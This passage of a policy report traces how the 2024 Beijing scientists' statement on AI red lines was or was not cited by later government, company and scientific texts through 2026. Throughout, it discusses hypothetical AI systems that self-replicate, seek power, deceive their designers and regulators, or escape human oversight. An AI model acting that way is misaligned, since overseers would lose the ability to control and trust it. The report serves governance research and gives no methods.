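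No known critic has accused the Beijing signatories of neglecting present harms. Sheehan mentions the general argument that speculative catastrophes distract from problems such as biased sentencing algorithms, but declines to take sides. The objection would apply best to the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety. The signatories did not define "safety" research, so the money could go entirely to distant dangers or partly to present ones.

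### Later use as evidence of Chinese views

By 2026, Western advocates were still citing some of the Chinese signatories as evidence that China would cooperate on AI. In April, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, collected such evidence in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The paper begins by claiming that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on global AI governance. It quotes Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi alongside a vice premier and an ambassador, and reports that Xue Lan shares their concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. This mix blurs the difference between scientists' opinions and official policy, although MIRI identifies each speaker.

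MIRI's memo does not mention the Beijing statement or IDAIS, though it notes that Zeng signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The omission is odd because Yao, Xue and Zeng all signed the Beijing statement, which makes more specific demands than the extinction statement. MIRI may have overlooked it or preferred individual quotations.

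MIRI updated the memo in October 2026 and still left the statement out. It added remarks by Xue and Zeng from a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, and a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Anyone who wants to show that China's leaders take this danger seriously can now quote Xi and rely less on what scientists signed in 2024.

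## Did governments, AI companies or international bodies refer to the statement?

No reference to the Beijing statement or the meeting has turned up in a government or UN text from 2024. Several of those texts contain similar ideas, and one contains a very similar phrase. The scientists themselves made the clearest later reference at their next meeting.

### Why similar wording proves little

A direct reference names or cites the statement or the meeting, while a parallel only makes a similar point and can have many causes. People were already discussing red lines for AI before March 2024. Premier Li Qiang had called for one at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, so a Chinese official who used the phrase that spring was at least as likely to be echoing him as the scientists.

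The scientists had recommended "clear red lines" even earlier, in the first IDAIS statement, at Ditchley Park in October 2023. Stuart Russell's research centre, CHAI, published the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wanted any AI system that crossed a line shut down immediately, along with all its copies, but they did not define the lines. They also asked governments to register models above a certain capability and to require independent audits of developers.

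The Beijing signatories added the list of five lines, the international audit of each country's rules, and the link between that audit and market access. An official text that shares only the phrase "red lines" or the idea of registration is therefore poor evidence that its drafters had read the Beijing statement. A text that repeated several items from the list, or some of its unusual wording, would be better evidence.

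### The official texts of 2024

| Document | Date in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI | 21 March | Neither |
| Speech by Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui | 24 March | Neither, in the published summary |
| US and Chinese accounts of the Geneva talks | May | Neither, in the passages quoted by the press |
| Interim International Scientific Report | May | Not checked |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex | 21 May | Neither |
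| Seoul company commitments | 21 May | Parallel |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Parallel |
| Shanghai Declaration | July | Neither |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | 9 September | Parallel |
| Final report of the UN advisory body | 19 September | Not checked |

Either of the two unchecked reports may cite the statement, because its signatories worked on both. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and Zeng Yi was a member of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which produced *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The searches also did not cover the records of the British Parliament and the US Congress, where a member or a witness could have mentioned the statement.

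The UN General Assembly had the least opportunity to respond. The draft of its resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is dated 11 March, the day the dialogue ended. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March, four days after FAR.AI announced the statement. The resolution excludes military AI and concentrates on sustainable development and the gap between rich and poor countries. The closest it comes to a prohibition is a call for states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This would limit how people use AI, whereas most of the Beijing red lines concern what an AI system can do.

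Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, gave a keynote speech at the China Development Forum two weeks after the scientists met, but the summary of it in the newsletter AI Safety in China includes nothing about red lines or the scientists. Wu had represented China at the British AI Safety Summit in 2023. According to the newsletter, he said in the speech that AI could surpass people in some domains and threaten humanity's common interests. The more specific dangers he named were fake information, leaks of private data and misuse.

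Wu apparently did not cite the Bletchley Declaration either, although China had signed it at the summit he attended. He referred instead to the UN resolution and China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. If he left out a declaration his government had signed, the fact that he didn't mention the unofficial Beijing statement reveals little about what he thought of it.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May to discuss AI risks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies in the delegation, including the foreign ministry and Wu's ministry. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* quotes Watson's complaint about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese foreign ministry's protest against American restrictions. The ministry nevertheless described the exchanges as in-depth, professional and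 constructive, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2024) found "very limited consensus" and no agreement.

Neither government mentions the scientists' proposal in the passages these outlets quote. But governments publish only short accounts of such talks, and the delegates may have discussed the red lines in private.

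The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) came out of the World AI Conference in July, where Li Qiang gave the opening remarks. It calls for human supervision of AI, testing based on levels of risk, and cooperation to keep AI out of terrorists' hands, but it does not use the term "red line". It also calls for respecting each country's right to make AI laws that suit its own conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the international audit that the Beijing signatories wanted.

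At a forum that Concordia AI held during the conference, most of the speakers who mentioned red lines had signed the statement. According to Concordia AI (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin called for clear red lines and Zeng Yi explained why they matter. Zhuang Mudi, the Shanghai official who opened the forum, cited the Bletchley Declaration and China's governance initiative. Two speakers who had not signed the statement expressed views similar to the scientists'. Wei Kai, of a government-backed think tank, said that its safety tests helped to assess red lines or bottom lines. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, a figure he may have taken from the Ditchley or the Beijing statement.

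### The two closest parallels

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on a statement at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May. China was not among them. The text, published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists abilities that could make an AI system severely dangerous. These include helping non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight through deception or replication "without explicit human approval or permission".

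The Beijing signatories wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ministers' wording is similar enough that someone who worked on it may have read the scientists' statement. But both groups could have drawn on the same earlier discussions, since the Chinese standard of February 2024 had already listed the same dangers. The ministers also left out two of the five Beijing red lines, on power seeking and cyberattacks.

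The bigger difference is that the ministers did not forbid any of these abilities. They planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. A company with good enough safeguards could therefore build a system that the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said in its headline that the countries would "set red lines", a term the ministers had not used. Anyone who read only the headline could easily have thought the ministers had adopted the scientists' proposal.

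The closest Chinese parallel to the statement is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, released on 9 September 2024. The committee warns that AI may one day acquire resources by itself, replicate, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It also warns of automated cyberattacks, and of AI that makes it much easier for non-experts to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Four of the five Beijing red lines have a counterpart in the framework, but the one on deceiving designers and regulators does not.

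The committee treats these dangers as risks to manage, and one of its principles is to prioritize innovation. It lists loss of control last among the risks, under ethics. The technical measures it proposes for ethical risks deal with discrimination and with emergency controls in important sectors, so they would do little to stop an AI system from copying itself.

TC260 also recommends registering AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, much as the Beijing signatories did. But Chinese legal scholars had made a similar proposal in a draft AI law they published on 16 March, the day before FAR.AI announced the statement. Their draft has 96 articles, according to AI Safety in China, so they had presumably written most of it before the scientists met. TC260 names the Global AI Governance Initiative as the policy behind its framework.

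The committee published a second version of the framework in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes this version as showing growing concern about loss of control. This brings the framework closer to the scientists' fears, but doesn't show that the scientists caused the change.

### Brian Tse's remarks in Seoul

Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, told ministers at the Seoul summit about the Beijing red lines. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the summit. In his remarks, which Concordia AI published, Tse said that "a recent dialogue in Beijing" attended by Bengio and other leading scientists had reached a consensus on five red lines. He gave deception and autonomous replication as examples.

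Tse was plainly citing the meeting, although he did not name IDAIS or give the statement's title. He wanted governments to agree on red lines, test AI systems continuously for signs that they were approaching one, and prepare responses in case they did. He recommended several sources, including the Beijing consensus, and put the Bletchley Declaration first.

Tse spoke for his own organisation, not for China. Both of his examples appear in the ministers' statement, and the ministers wrote that they had based it on their discussion that day. This doesn't establish that he influenced the text, because governments usually negotiate such texts before a summit begins, and Tse spoke on the day the ministers issued theirs. His remarks show that officials from many countries heard about the Beijing red lines, but not that they acted on them.

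### What the companies promised

By signing the Beijing statement, Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, publicly supported demands on firms like their own. Critics can quote those demands back at them, but the signatures did not bind their companies. Li's signature is even weaker evidence of his employer's position than Zhang's, because a head of research, unlike a chief executive, does not normally set policy for a whole company.

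Zhipu made a firmer promise ten weeks later. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 organisations listed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which the risks from its models would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

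That last promise resembles a red line, but each company sets its own threshold. The commitments don't list forbidden abilities or refer to the Beijing statement. They do require a company's thresholds to align with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. A treaty based on the five red lines would therefore have affected the companies' thresholds, but the Beijing statement did not, even though Zhipu's chief executive had signed it.

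The searches did not cover the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or any that Zhipu has produced, so those policies may refer to the statement. A restriction on help with biological weapons, for example, would be similar to the statement but would count as a reference only if the policy cited the Beijing text.

### The line from Beijing to Venice

When the scientists met again in Venice in September 2024, they wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that developers must convince national authorities that their systems stay within red lines, and they cited their own Beijing statement by name for examples. This is the clearest direct reference found in a policy proposal from 2024.

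The Venice signatories said that scientists still needed to agree more fully on risks and red lines. They also proposed that regulators set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line, and that developers be required to test models above those levels much more rigorously. This partly addresses the Beijing lines' lack of measurable limits, because a regulator could act before having to decide whether a model had crossed a line.

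The plan for enforcement became more gradual. A new international body would first help countries agree on a minimum set of safety measures. Later, it might set standards and back them with penalties, possibly including limits on market access. The spending demand may also have changed, but the published copies differ. In the version Noema printed, independent research funds should eventually grow to a third of AI research and development, while the copy in the AGORA database gives only "a significant fraction".

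Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement, whereas no one from a Western developer of frontier AI had signed in Beijing. Another new signatory was Ong Chen Hui, assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed both statements. The list of signatories does not show that Ong or Lam signed on behalf of Singapore, or that Bowman signed on behalf of Anthropic.

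Of the 33 people IDAIS lists as Venice signatories, 18 had also signed in Beijing. The four Chinese businessmen who signed in Beijing, including Zhang Peng and Li Hang, are not on the Venice list, although Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, is. The citation shows that the scientists still stood by the red lines six months later, but it is not evidence that anyone else had adopted them.

Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, also signed in Venice. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for severe risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks among its subjects. Researchers then tested 18 leading models against both the red lines and the indicators.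 No developer is known to have come closer to what the Beijing signatories wanted, and the laboratory's connection with IDAIS makes some influence plausible. But Concordia AI's summary does not credit the Beijing statement, and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed his own warning lines and red lines in July 2024, before the Venice meeting.

### The Shanghai and London dialogues

The scientists returned to red lines in Shanghai in July 2025. According to IDAIS, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The emphasis on verification suggests they saw that the earlier list was hard to test. They also argued that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, whereas the Beijing signatories had mainly described a future danger. The organisers'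 summary does not mention the Beijing statement, but Concordia AI found that much of the content was similar to earlier IDAIS statements.

Contact with Chinese officials had become more visible by then. The organisers, without naming anyone, again said that the scientists had presented their statement to senior officials. But Geoffrey Hinton also met that week with Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member, and with a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts of those meetings refer to AI safety in general terms and do not show whether anyone discussed red lines.

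In London in 2026, the scientists narrowed their focus to criminals and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. These threats roughly match two of the Beijing red lines. Tsinghua University's summary of the London declaration mentions loss of control as a further challenge, but it doesn't mention red lines or the Beijing statement.

### The Global Call and the new US–China dialogue

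In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its text does not name IDAIS or the Beijing statement, or specify what the red lines should be.

A background article on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is more clearly connected to the statement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* cites the IDAIS scientists' call for red lines without specifying a meeting, then raises the question of how a regulator could test whether an AI system is "unduly increasing its power and influence". That phrase is in quotation marks in the article and matches the Beijing line on power seeking almost exactly, so the article's writers had very probably read the statement.

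The OECD published the article with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. Its authors use the line mainly as an example of a bad definition. An AI system that answers persuasively, or that looks for more computing power to finish a harmless task, might count as seeking power. They suggest forbidding actions that leave a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which still contains the word "substantially". They think self-replication is easier to define because people can identify the actions involved. They also doubt that developers of today's language models could prove compliance with any such rule, and conclude that they would have to design their systems differently.

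The most recent occasion to refer to the statement is the official dialogue on AI that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026, the first since the Geneva talks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) cites IDAIS as one of the places where experts already discuss the misuse of AI, but does not mention the Beijing statement. Xiao has a close connection to one of the signatories, Fu Ying, who has led the Tsinghua University centre where Xiao is deputy director.

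Her proposals are more modest than the scientists' and include voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, and emergency contacts in each government. She wrote at the end of August that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. The sources found do not show whether the two governments have since taken up red lines.
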